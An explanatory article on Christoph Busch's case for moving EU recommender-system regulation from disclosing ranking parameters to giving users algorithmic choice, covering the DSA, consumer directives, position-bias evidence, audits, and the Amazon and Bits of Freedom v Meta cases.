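# Christoph Busch on recommender systems: from algorithmic transparency to algorithmic choice

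## Busch's argument and the three kinds of regulation it compares

A recommender system automatically suggests items to an online platform's users or decides the order and prominence of those items. Amazon uses one to list kettles, Airbnb to list holiday flats, and TikTok to pick the next video. Between 2019 and 2022, the European Union passed several laws on recommender systems, which mostly require platforms to explain in general terms how they rank things. Christoph Busch, a German law professor, thinks this disclosure is not enough. He wants the law to also give users control over the ranking and let them replace the platform's recommender with someone else's.

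Busch teaches at the University of Osnabrück and directs its European Legal Studies Institute. He works on consumer law, platform governance and the regulation of algorithms. His profile page at CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, lists reports on harmful interface design and, from February 2026, on EU consumer law for the digital age.

Busch first presented the argument in a paper at a conference in Bonn in December 2021, when the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online intermediaries, was still a proposal. A few months earlier, an amendment tabled in a committee of the European Parliament would have required the largest platforms to allow outside recommender systems. By 2023, when the paper had grown into a book chapter, the DSA had become law without the amendment. Busch welcomes the Act as a first step from transparency to choice, but calls the step hesitant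 and incomplete. He concludes that a choice-based approach "may indeed be the wave of the future".

The chapter deals mostly with online retail, which Busch chose because the debate had concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and TikTok and had neglected shops. This limits what his evidence can support. Findings on hotel bookings, for example, do not carry over to news without further argument, because a shop's ranking affects what people buy and at what price, whereas a news feed's ranking affects what they hear about.

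### What the law counts as a ranking

Engineers define a recommender system by its purpose, which is to suggest items that a particular user will probably like. They then distinguish systems by technique. Collaborative filtering uses what similar users chose, content-based filtering uses the features of items the user liked before, and knowledge-based systems use rules about what the user needs. Many real systems combine these techniques.

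EU law defines recommender systems without reference to their technique or to what the user likes. Under the DSA, a recommender system is any "fully or partially automated system" with which a platform suggests or prioritises information, or otherwise determines its "relative order or prominence". EU consumer law instead uses the word "ranking", as does the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), known as the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which protects traders who sell through platforms. The regulation defines ranking as the relative prominence given to goods, services or search results, "irrespective of the technological means used". Busch observes that the two terms mean more or less the same thing, because both are defined by a system's output.

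This makes the rules very broad. A larger pin on a map counts as a ranking, even though it isn't a list. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the biggest "gatekeeper" platforms, even the single product that a voice assistant reads out is a ranking. A shop that automatically sorts its goods by profit, regardless of what customers like, operates a recommender system in the legal sense, though an engineer might not call it one.

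The chapter gives the wrong article numbers for two definitions. Busch cites the DSA definition as Article 2(s), but in the adopted text from the Council of the EU it is Article 3, point (s). Article 2 covers the Act's scope, and Busch cites it for that purpose elsewhere in the chapter. He also cites the definition of "ranking" in the Platform-to-Business Regulation as Article 2(1)(m), but it is in Article 2(8). He quotes both definitions correctly, so the errors don't affect his argument.

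The legal definition of profiling does depend on what happens inside the system. *General provisions*, the opening chapter of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as interests or behaviour. Nobody can tell whether profiling produced a list of kettles without knowing which data went in.

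### Five premises and a conclusion

Busch compares three kinds of regulation. The first is algorithmic transparency, under which platforms disclose how their rankings work. The other two are forms of algorithmic choice, under which users can change how the rankings work, by choosing either among options the platform provides or among recommenders from competing suppliers. The argument for going as far as competing suppliers needs five premises, though Busch does not number them.

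1. Rankings steer what people choose, and platforms have interests of their own in the outcome.
2. Disclosure does not let consumers correct this. Busch doubts that shoppers read an explanation of ranking criteria at the moment of buying, or could digest it if they did.
3. Options chosen by the platform leave the platform in control. The only alternative that the DSA guarantees, and only on very large platforms, is a ranking without profiling. Someone who would like to sort by environmental criteria depends on the platform's goodwill.
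4. Competing recommenders would widen the choice. Busch imagines a market for them, "RecommenderTech", on the model of the financial start-ups that grew up once banks had to open their accounts to outside services.
5. Interoperability rules, which oblige a platform to let outside services connect to it, could make such recommenders possible. Busch thinks the DMA has opened this door "at least a little bit".

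Busch concludes that the law should go beyond transparency, but he does not want to abolish disclosure. A person choosing between two recommenders still needs to know how they differ.

Busch's argument can survive the failure of some of these premises. He acknowledges that third-party recommenders may not be economically viable. If they aren't, his proposal for a market fails, but his demand for better controls within the platform's own system can stand. The whole argument does depend on the claim that rankings steer choices and that platforms have a stake in how they do so. Without that claim, there is no problem for either transparency or choice to solve.

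### Do rankings steer choices?

For this claim Busch relies mainly on *Algorithms* (2021), a review by the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The review describes position bias, the tendency to pick options because they are near the top of a list, regardless of their relevance, price or quality. The effect is stronger on phones and stronger still with voice assistants, which offer one or very few suggestions at a time.

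Position bias is hard to prove because platforms try to put the most relevant items first. A hotel at the top may get more clicks because of its place or because it is a better hotel. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, separated the two effects with data from an experiment at the travel site Expedia. The data cover 166,036 hotel searches between November 2012 and June 2013, with about 4.5 million observations of displayed hotels. People saw Expedia's usual ranking in roughly two thirds of the searches and a random order in the rest, where a hotel's place did not depend on its quality.

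When hotels were listed in random order, and with price, stars, reviews and location held constant, people were about 6 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five places than one in place 21 or lower. The advantage was under 3 points for places six to ten and shrank further down the list. Once people had clicked on a hotel, its place made no measurable difference to whether they booked it.

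People might click on hotels at the top because they believe the platform puts better hotels there, or because they don't bother to look further. Expedia placed advertisements for unnamed discount hotels in fixed slots, which made it possible to test these explanations. Such an advertisement moves the hotels below it down one place without changing their order, so it gives people no reason to think those hotels are worse. The hotels still got fewer clicks, which suggests that people click at the top because looking further takes effort.

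The published article, *The Power of Rankings* (2018), estimates the average position effect, the cost of looking further down the list, at $1.92. The dissertation estimated it at $2.64, and some earlier studies of hotel rankings, which had no random lists, produced estimates as high as $35. Expedia released only searches with at least one click and over-represented those that ended in a booking, so the data leave out people who looked at a random list and gave up without clicking.

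The experiment supports Busch, though in a narrower sense than the word "steer" might suggest. A high position affected which hotels people opened, but it did not lead them to book a hotel that they had opened and disliked. This is still a good deal of influence, because people clicked on exactly one hotel in 93% of the searches in the data. A different ranking could change which hotels people open, as Busch's argument requires.

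The other half of the premise concerns the platform's own interests. The CMA found that some hotel booking sites ranked hotels partly by the commission they paid, without making this clear to consumers. The companies it investigated promised to be open about the practice. Australia's competition regulator found that the comparison site Trivago gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid it, while leading consumers to believe that its comparison was impartial. Busch adds a milder case from Airbnb, which says its algorithm makes sure new listings show up well. This helps new hosts and Airbnb, which wants to keep them, but does not obviously help guests looking for the best flat.

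Platforms and their customers often have compatible interests. Ursu simulated a ranking that ordered hotels by their estimated value to the consumer. Compared with Expedia's ranking, it nearly doubled consumer welfare and raised bookings by at least 2.55% and revenue by as much as 4.59%. These estimates come from a model rather than a trial, but they make sense because a travel site that earns commission on bookings has good reason to show people hotels they will book. Interests conflict when two options would suit the customer about equally well and one pays the platform more, or when customers cannot easily switch to another platform.

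Personalised rankings also allow what the CMA calls price steering. Suppose two people search the same shop for headphones, and each pair costs the same for both of them. The shop predicts from their past purchases that one of them will pay more, so it puts a €300 pair at the top of her list and an €80 pair at the top of his. The shop gets much of what it would get from charging each customer the most they would pay, and outsiders will find this harder to detect than personalised prices.

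How often this happens is unclear. The review found little evidence of retailers openly showing different prices to different people. Personalised rankings are common. In a 2018 European Commission mystery-shopping exercise, 61% of 160 e-commerce sites personalised the order of their search results. But that figure counts personalisation of any kind, including the useful kind. This evidence suggests that shops are well placed to practise price steering, and Busch writes only that personalised rankings "could" have such effects.

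### An invented example: three kettles

A small calculation shows how the three kinds of regulation differ. All the numbers are invented. An online shop sells three kettles and gives each a score:

0.5 × predicted purchase + 0.3 × the shop's margin + 0.2 × reviews

The shop predicts the purchase from the customer's history, so the purchase term in its formula relies on profiling. An outside supplier offers a different formula, 0.6 × reviews + 0.4 × energy rating.

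| Kettle | Predicted purchase | Margin | Reviews | Energy rating | Shop's score | Score without profiling | Outside supplier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The shop ranks the kettles A, B, C. Kettle B has the worst reviews of the three and would drop to last if the formula didn't include the margin.

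If the law requires disclosure, the shop publishes a page explaining that it considers predicted interest, its own margin and customer reviews, in that order of importance. The list remains A, B, C. A customer who reads the page may become warier, but she cannot tell from a general description of the criteria that B is the kettle with the high margin.

If the law then requires an option without profiling, the shop can comply by deleting the first term. The scores fall to 0.18, 0.37 and 0.27, and B, the most profitable kettle, moves to the top. The margin now has 60% of the remaining weight, up from 30% of the total. The customer gains some privacy but gets a list that serves the shop better than the old one did. Other numbers would give other results, and the shop could reweight its formula in the customer's favour, but a duty to offer a ranking without profiling does not require it to.

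The outside supplier's formula ranks C first by a wide margin. C was last on the shop's list, and if that list had held three hundred kettles, the customer would probably never have opened C's page. This is the kind of choice Busch has in mind. One drawback is that the outside formula uses no information about her, while the shop had estimated that she was more than twice as likely to buy A as C. She would also have to trust the new supplier, which might take commissions from kettle makers too.

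## Disclosure of ranking parameters and its limits

In the kettle example, the shop published a page listing its criteria in order of importance. Four provisions of EU law require platforms to publish similar information. Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation is meant for traders who sell through platforms. Two provisions are meant for consumers: Article 7(4a) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, and Article 6a(1) of the Consumer Rights Directive, which covers what traders must tell people before a contract. Article 27 of the DSA is meant for everyone who uses an online platform, whether or not they buy anything.

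Busch compares the four provisions by their purpose, their audience, who has to disclose, what they have to disclose, and where.

| Provision | Purpose | Audience | Who must disclose | What | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Art. 5 | Help traders improve their visibility | Traders and website owners | Platforms that put traders in touch with consumers; search engines | Main parameters, reasons for their relative importance, effect of payments | Terms and conditions; for search engines, a public description |
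| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Art. 7(4a) | Protect consumers from biased rankings | Consumers | Marketplaces and comparison sites, but not search engines | Main parameters and their relative importance | A section directly accessible from the search results |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Art. 6a(1) | Protect consumers from biased rankings | Consumers | Marketplaces on which consumers conclude contracts | Main parameters and their relative importance | A section directly accessible from the offers |
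| DSA, Art. 27(1) and (2) | Inform users and limit wider harm to society | Users; in Busch's reading, also authorities and researchers | Online platforms that use recommender systems | Main parameters, reasons for their relative importance, any options for changing them | Terms and conditions |

None of these provisions requires a platform to publish its algorithm. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a platform may withhold details that would let traders manipulate the ranking. To do so, it has to show with reasonable certainty that disclosure would make manipulation possible and so harm consumers. Busch points out that a general warning about "gaming" is not enough.

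The consumer rules have large gaps. Article 7(4a) applies only to search results, so a marketplace need not explain how it ranks the products on its home page. It also does not cover retailers whose sites search only their own stock. Article 6a(1) does not cover price comparison sites that send people elsewhere to buy, and Busch is unsure how far it covers shopping posts on Instagram. Article 27 of the DSA is much broader and applies to Spotify and Tinder as well as to shops. The Commission had wanted it to bind only platforms with more than 45 million users, but the negotiators extended it to smaller ones.

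A marketplace such as Amazon falls under all four provisions. It has to explain its ranking to traders and to users in general in its terms and conditions, and to consumers on a page they can reach from the results. The DSA applies "without prejudice" to the other three laws, but Busch finds it unclear what this means. The older laws might take precedence over the DSA altogether, or only on the matters they regulate, which do not include the user's controls over a ranking. He suspects that the EU now has too many rules on rankings, after having too few.

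### What a shopper can learn

Busch's first doubt about disclosure concerns the term "main parameters". The recitals of the directive that introduced the consumer rules describe these as the parameters that are "most significant" in determining a ranking, individually or collectively, but set no threshold. Busch asks whether they are the parameters that account for half of the result. If a platform gave twenty criteria a weight of 5% each, any ten of them would meet that test, so it would not identify which ones are the main parameters.

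The weights may also change. Shops adjust their rankings for Black Friday and Christmas, and many platforms run A/B tests, showing different versions to different groups of customers to see which works best. Two customers can then see lists ranked by different formulas, even though the published description is the same. Busch accepts that it would be disproportionate to make platforms update the description in real time.

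Airbnb shows how little a list of parameters may convey. When Busch checked its websites in February 2022, the British site described a search algorithm with more than 100 signals, including guest reviews, competitive pricing, instant booking, the host's response time and "superhost" status. The Irish site mentioned only "many factors", some with more impact than others, even though Ireland is in the EU and Britain is not.

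The Irish site disclosed that it boosts new listings, so disclosure worked to some extent. But a guest who reads this cannot tell which flats on her screen moved up because they are new, or how far they moved.

The consumer directives require a general explanation of how a ranking works, but they do not entitle consumers to an explanation of an individual result. This matters most for personalised rankings, because a platform can disclose that it uses purchase history without telling customers what it has inferred from theirs.

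Busch finds it difficult to see how a platform could explain a complex ranking, even in general terms, in a form that the average consumer can digest. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which uses this consumer as its standard, describes them as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The consumer directives require the explanation to be easy to reach from the results, but the DSA lets platforms put it in their terms and conditions. Busch suspects that even the drafters did not expect users to read it there. The Council proposed that the largest platforms should show the information where the ranking appears, but the final Act does not require this.

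Busch gives no figures on how many people open these explanations, but *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) offers an economic argument for his doubts. People buying washing powder settle for one that is good enough rather than look for the best on the market, and reading about ranking parameters takes attention they would rather save. To notice that a ranking was slowly getting worse, they would have to keep comparing it with the rankings of other services, which takes even more attention. A customer who did notice might have no better service to switch to. Budzinski and Karg conclude that the DSA's transparency duties may prove to be a "paper tiger" or an annoyance like cookie pop-ups.

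Budzinski and Karg allow for exceptions, such as people searching more carefully when they plan a special holiday. They deduced their conclusion from a model of behaviour and published it before Article 27 applied to any platform. They give good reasons to expect that people will ignore disclosures, but do not measure whether people do. Their reasoning is also a problem for Busch's case for algorithmic choice, because changing a ranking's settings takes attention too, and they expect people to tire of that just as quickly.

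### Traders, authorities and researchers

Disclosure may still be useful to people other than shoppers. In 2020, the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, writing about social media, distinguished between disclosures for users, for public authorities, and for academics and civil society. Busch adopts this idea but thinks that, for online retail, the law should also distinguish consumers from traders.

Traders have a strong reason to read explanations of how rankings work. A hotel owner who learns that good photographs raise her position on a booking site can decide whether to pay for them, and whether any "ranking booster" the site sells is worth the price. She may also understand a more technical explanation than her guests would, and the Platform-to-Business Regulation allows for this by judging clarity from the perspective of an average business user.

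There is some evidence that traders use these rights. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands report in an informal position paper, *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, that some of them have received a "notable number" of complaints from traders about rankings. The paper gives no count and was written to save the Regulation, but this is still more evidence than anyone has presented for shoppers.

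On Busch's reading of Article 27, disclosure is also useful to authorities. He was puzzled that the DSA puts the parameters in the terms and conditions, where users are unlikely to see them, yet requires more detail than the consumer directives, including the reasons for each parameter's importance. This makes sense if the disclosure is mainly a record for investigators. Under Article 40 of the DSA, the Commission or a national authority can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system, and can then compare the explanation with the published version.

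Approved researchers can obtain data under the same article, which Budzinski and Karg consider an improvement. Each user of a personalised service sees only her own ranking, so a systematic bias may show up only when someone compares many users' rankings.

Disclosures would also be more useful if people could compare them. The consumer directives require platforms to indicate the relative importance of their parameters but do not specify how. Busch suggests percentages, for example 70% for the top five parameters and 30% for the other fifteen. He also draws on a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and colleagues to suggest a standard "nutrition label" for rankings, perhaps with pictograms.

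A label listing the weight of each ranking criterion would show if one shop gave its profit margin 30% of the weight and another gave it none. It could also mislead, because a criterion with half the weight has no effect on the order if all the items score the same on it.

### How auditors have checked Article 27

A published explanation is useful only if it is true. The DSA requires very large platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, by firms that the platforms choose and pay. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four reports from the first round, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, covering roughly August 2023 to June 2024. For Article 27, it examines how the auditors tested the controls that let users change a ranking, but not whether they compared the published parameters with the ones the platforms actually use.

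The auditors tested the same duty in different ways. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after it changed a setting. It concluded that the setting influenced the main parameters, but did not report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed in two nearly identical reports that the setting existed and was easy to reach.

KPMG tried to find out whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period. It could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems, and it gave TikTok a negative conclusion. TikTok's result was worse than those of the other platforms, whose auditors did not admit such limits in their evidence. The confidential versions of the reports may contain better tests, but outsiders cannot see them.

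The ranking parameters are probably harder to audit than the controls, since anyone can see whether a button exists. Earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite found that the DSA doesn't define "plain and intelligible language" or the "most significant" criteria, so platforms and auditors make up their own benchmarks. Busch found the same vagueness in the consumer directives.

Other research they cite shows that explanations can be false. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok attached these explanations to individual videos, so a right to an explanation of each result would not solve the problem unless someone also checked the explanations.

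Solarova and colleagues recommend tests with simulated users, but concede that current tests are artificial and hard to replicate. A researcher could, for instance, set up accounts that differ only in viewing history and check whether the recommendations differ as the platform's description implies.

### Planned changes to the rules

The Platform-to-Business Regulation is still in force, but the Commission wants to repeal it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argues that the DSA has made large parts of the Regulation redundant, as ProMarket's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. A few articles would continue to apply until the end of 2032, but Article 5 would not.

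Member state governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament did not yet have one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus Legislative Tracker* lists a committee vote on an opinion in November but no final adoption.

The Commission is partly right about redundancy. Article 27 of the DSA also requires platforms to publish their main parameters and explain why they matter, and traders can read this information too. But Article 27 does not cover search engines and has no specific rule on paid boosts. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands add that traders would lose Article 7 of the Regulation, which requires platforms to disclose how they treat their own products differently from other sellers' products. If Busch is right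 that platforms have their own interests in a ranking, this differential treatment is among the more useful things to disclose. Traders would also lose the help of their national authorities, since the DSA leaves most supervision to the country where a platform is based.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal of 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The Commission intends to keep the directive's substance, including the provisions on misleading omissions to which Article 7(4a) belongs, so the duty to explain rankings to consumers should survive. The new rules the Commission announces concern other subjects, such as manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features.

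Enforcement would become stricter. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive to reduce traders' administrative burden.

### Disclosure for AI agents

In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law*, a blog post of March 2026, Busch considers AI agents that can search, compare and buy on a consumer's behalf. Such an agent could also read disclosures for the consumer. It can process far more information than a person, so the old objection that disclosure overloads people loses much of its force.

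Lawmakers could respond by relaxing disclosure duties and letting agents find the facts themselves, but consumers would then depend heavily on the quality of their agent. Busch would rather require traders to publish more information in a structured, machine-readable form, from which the agent selects what matters to its user. He calls this "agentic disclosures". One of his examples is the EU's digital product passport, a record of a product's materials, manufacture and repair options, which will become mandatory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030.

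Busch hoped that the Digital Fairness Act would make consumer law "agent-ready". On the day the Commission published its proposal, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) left open whether the Act would protect people well where AI agents are involved.

The post does not discuss rankings. If its reasoning extends to them, it weakens the objection that nobody reads the explanations, because an agent can read the terms and conditions that shoppers skip. Busch's other objections would remain. For example, an agent that knows Airbnb uses more than 100 signals, but can name only five, still cannot work out why a particular flat ranked first.

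## Choice among options that the platform provides

The DSA requires platforms to explain their rankings and gives users some power to change them. Two articles cover this power, and they apply to different companies.

Article 27(3) applies to smaller platforms as well as very large ones. Any platform that offers several versions of its recommender system must give users a direct and easy way to choose one and to change that choice at any time. The article doesn't require platforms to offer several versions, so it does not affect a shop with a single ranking formula.

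Article 38 requires an actual alternative, but only from very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Instagram ranks the posts on its home page, the short videos in its Reels section and the comments under a post, so an alternative for the home page alone would probably not be enough.

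On a very large platform with a personalised feed, Article 38 guarantees a second option, and Article 27(3) requires an easy way to reach it. Busch calls the control panel that users need for this a "recommender switchboard". As with disclosure, the negotiators required smaller platforms to provide a switch too, but they did not require them to offer a ranking without profiling. Busch therefore considers the move from transparency to choice "rather limited".

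### Who writes the menu

Busch mainly objects that the platform still decides which other options to offer. Even the option without profiling that Article 38 guarantees can disappoint users. In the kettle example, it ranked the shop's most profitable kettle first.

Busch hopes that voluntary standards from bodies such as CEN and ISO will lead to a uniform and user-friendly switchboard. This would help people who move between platforms and have to look for the switch each time, but it would not give them more options to choose from.

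Busch cites Leerssen, who objects that the DSA treats choice too narrowly, as a matter of selecting algorithmic weightings. What people see on social media also depends on whom they follow and block, and on whether the next video plays automatically. In an online shop, filtering by price and brand may help a customer more than a second ranking formula would. The objection also applies to part of Busch's own programme, since a market for competing recommenders would mostly give people more formulas to choose from.

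### Dark patterns and Article 25

A platform can offer a required option but make it hard to find or tiresome to use. Designers call such manipulative interfaces "dark patterns". During the negotiations, the Council proposed a clause forbidding very large platforms from impairing users' autonomy when presenting their ranking options. Busch regrets that the clause was dropped and writes that the final Act mentions dark patterns only in Recital 67.

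Busch is right about the term "dark patterns" but overlooks Article 25, which bans the practice without naming it. According to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, an online copy of part of the Act, platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. This ban is broader than the clause Busch wanted, because it covers smaller platforms and the whole interface, including any switchboard. Recital 67, which Prighter also reproduces, describes dark patterns as distorting choice "either on purpose or in effect", which suggests that a regulator need not prove bad intentions.

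However, Article 25 applies less widely in online retail because Article 25(2) exempts practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR already covers. If a shop misleads consumers about its ranking options, the directive may well apply, and then Article 25 does not. Consumers still have the directive's protection, and the exemption does not affect the separate duty in Article 27(3) to make the switch easy to reach. Busch's worry about the interface is justified, but the Act addresses it more fully than he thought.

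### Amazon's challenge to the non-profiling option

Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision designating its store as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from some of the resulting duties, including those in Article 38. In its judgment of 19 November 2025, the General Court (2025) answered Amazon's objections to the non-profiling option as part of a wider argument about the freedom to conduct a business.

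Amazon argued that the option hurts customers because it makes the products most likely to interest them harder to find. The court replied that customers can keep the profiled ranking, and that those who try the alternative and dislike it can switch back. It concluded that Article 38 "cannot harm consumers of marketplaces" and that it strengthens their rights by letting them express a choice about what the shop offers them.

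Amazon also argued that profiling helps small and medium-sized sellers, and that without it the store would have to promote better-known companies. The judges were not persuaded, because harm to small sellers would not show that the law had infringed Amazon's own freedom to do business. Amazon's economic study found that profiling helps to sell niche products, but large companies can make niche products too. Amazon had also failed to explain why it could not let customers find such products by searching with their own criteria.

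That last suggestion resembles what Busch wants, since one of the criteria could be environmental. But the DSA does not oblige Amazon to offer such a search, so the remedy the court suggested depends on Amazon choosing to provide it.

Amazon also argued that the option was meant to expose people to a variety of news sources and made no sense in an online shop. The court held that the option could also improve consumer information on marketplaces. The judgment is relevant to Busch's doubt about how the DSA fits with the older consumer rules on marketplaces. It treats Article 38 as binding on Amazon but does not settle the matter for Article 27(3).

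The judgment is weaker evidence that the option helps customers, because EU lawmakers have broad discretion in this field and the court asks only whether a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". In its reasoning about switching back, the court also assumes that customers can tell when a ranking serves them badly. Someone who turns off profiling and then sees the high-margin kettle first has no obvious reason to suspect anything. Amazon has appealed, and the case is pending before the Court of Justice.

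### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court in 2025. The dispute was about whether people could realistically use those feeds. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Meta did not display the option prominently, and that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever the user closed them.

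In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and other European organisations complained to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator responsible for Meta. While that complaint was pending, Bits of Freedom asked the District Court of Amsterdam for an urgent interim order. On 2 October 2025, the court found that Meta had breached the DSA. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act, so moving to another part of the app can't plausibly count as a decision to undo that choice. It also reasoned that having to choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue". The court held that making users choose again breached Article 25 as well as Article 27(3).

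The court gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands. Meta had to remember their choice when they moved around the app or closed and reopened it. It also had to make the option directly accessible in several places where it was not, such as the Instagram home page on Android and the Reels sections of both services. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

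The case was urgent partly because of the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The day before the vote, the Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and more than two months after the election. It left out about 4% of users until mid-March, saying it was still fixing bugs.

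The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on 10 March. By then Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it had breached the DSA, though it still disagreed and wanted to contest the finding in full proceedings. The appeal judges therefore did not rule on the breach. They held that the case was still urgent after the election and doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million, because the old cap gave a company of Meta's means too little reason to comply. At €100,000 a day, Meta would now reach the cap after 100 days instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a cap of €100 million.

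Some accounts overstate what the Court of Appeal decided. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations behind the Irish complaint, says that the court confirmed Meta's continuing unlawful conduct. But the passage it quotes describes what Bits of Freedom's claims were meant to stop, and the court calls that conduct only "alleged".

Bits of Freedom also argued that the small "v" next to the words "For You", which users tap to reach the other feed in Instagram's iPhone app, was too obscure. The judges rejected this argument because they found it plausible enough, for an interim ruling, that people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu.

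Bits of Freedom also complained that people who choose the feed without profiling get an interface stripped of essential functions. Neither court ruled on this complaint because Bits of Freedom had not attached any claim to it. The issue may turn out to be the most important one for this kind of choice, because a platform could provide a prominent switch that remembers every choice and still keep people on the profiled feed by making the alternative worse.

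Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom reports in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (26 August 2026) that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders, though the two sides still disagree about whether it did so on time. Bits of Freedom needed months of testing to assess compliance. Meta introduced the changes in phases and showed different versions to different groups, so the testers often could not tell whether an unexpected screen was an experiment, a bug or a breach.

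Meta changed its apps only in the Netherlands. Users elsewhere in the EU depend mainly on the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which opened two investigations on 5 May 2026, more than a year after the complaint. The investigations concern access to the feed without profiling under Article 27(3) and possible manipulation under Article 25(1), according to its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). The regulator can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover. Meta has asked a court to halt both investigations, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026).

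The Dutch case supports Busch's claim that interface design can make a choice ineffective, since Meta offered the option but undid the user's selection at every visit. It also shows that a court can get such a design fixed within months. But it took a determined organisation to bring the case, and most Europeans did not benefit from it.

### How many people switch?

If few people use these options even when they are easy to find, better switches will not protect many users. Budzinski and Karg would expect low use, because they think people soon tire of paying attention to rankings. The Commission seems to lack good figures. In August 2025, nearly three years after the DSA was adopted, it invited tenders for research on how users interact with recommender systems. Fabbri quotes the call, whose topics include how often people switch to a recommender without profiling. He leaves open whether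 users will use more control if they get it.

A count of people using the non-profiled feed would be hard to interpret. People may stay with the profiled feed because they like it, because they never found the alternative or because the alternative lacks functions they need. On Facebook and Instagram, the old design reset the choice, so a count at a given moment would have missed people who had chosen the alternative earlier that day but had since been switched back.

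The Dutch ruling makes a better test possible. Since January 2026, Meta has had to remember users' choice of feed in the Netherlands but not in Belgium or Germany. Researchers could compare how many people in each country used the feed without profiling before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because publicity about the lawsuit may have encouraged Dutch users to try that feed, but it would be much better than a single total for judging whether the interface or a lack of interest had kept people away.

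Even if many people used the option, that would not prove that it protects anyone. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) criticises TikTok's 2025 risk assessment for measuring user tools by how many people adopt them and not by what the tools achieve. To find out whether a feed without profiling is better for people, someone would have to compare what they see and how they fare on that feed and on the ordinary one.

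### Changing the feed for everyone

In 2026, the Commission instead relied on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA against TikTok and Meta. These articles require very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those of their recommender systems. They concern the service that everyone gets, whereas an option under Article 38 helps only the people who select it. The Commission's findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them.

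The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system among the features at issue. TikTok already offered tools for limiting screen time, but the Commission found them ineffective because users can easily dismiss them. Parents need time and skill to use the parental controls. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll and adapting the recommender.

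In July, the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. Rankin (2026) reports in *EU accuses Meta of failing to tackle mental health risks* that regulators blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for contributing to "compulsive use". The Commission also objected to Meta's highly personalised recommendations, which it believes feed the urge to keep scrolling.

The finding of 6 November deals most directly with the ranking itself. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which TikTok responds to a user's interest in a topic such as sadness or body image by recommending more and more of the same. The European Commission warns in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that such repetition can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that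 the Commission's investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts.

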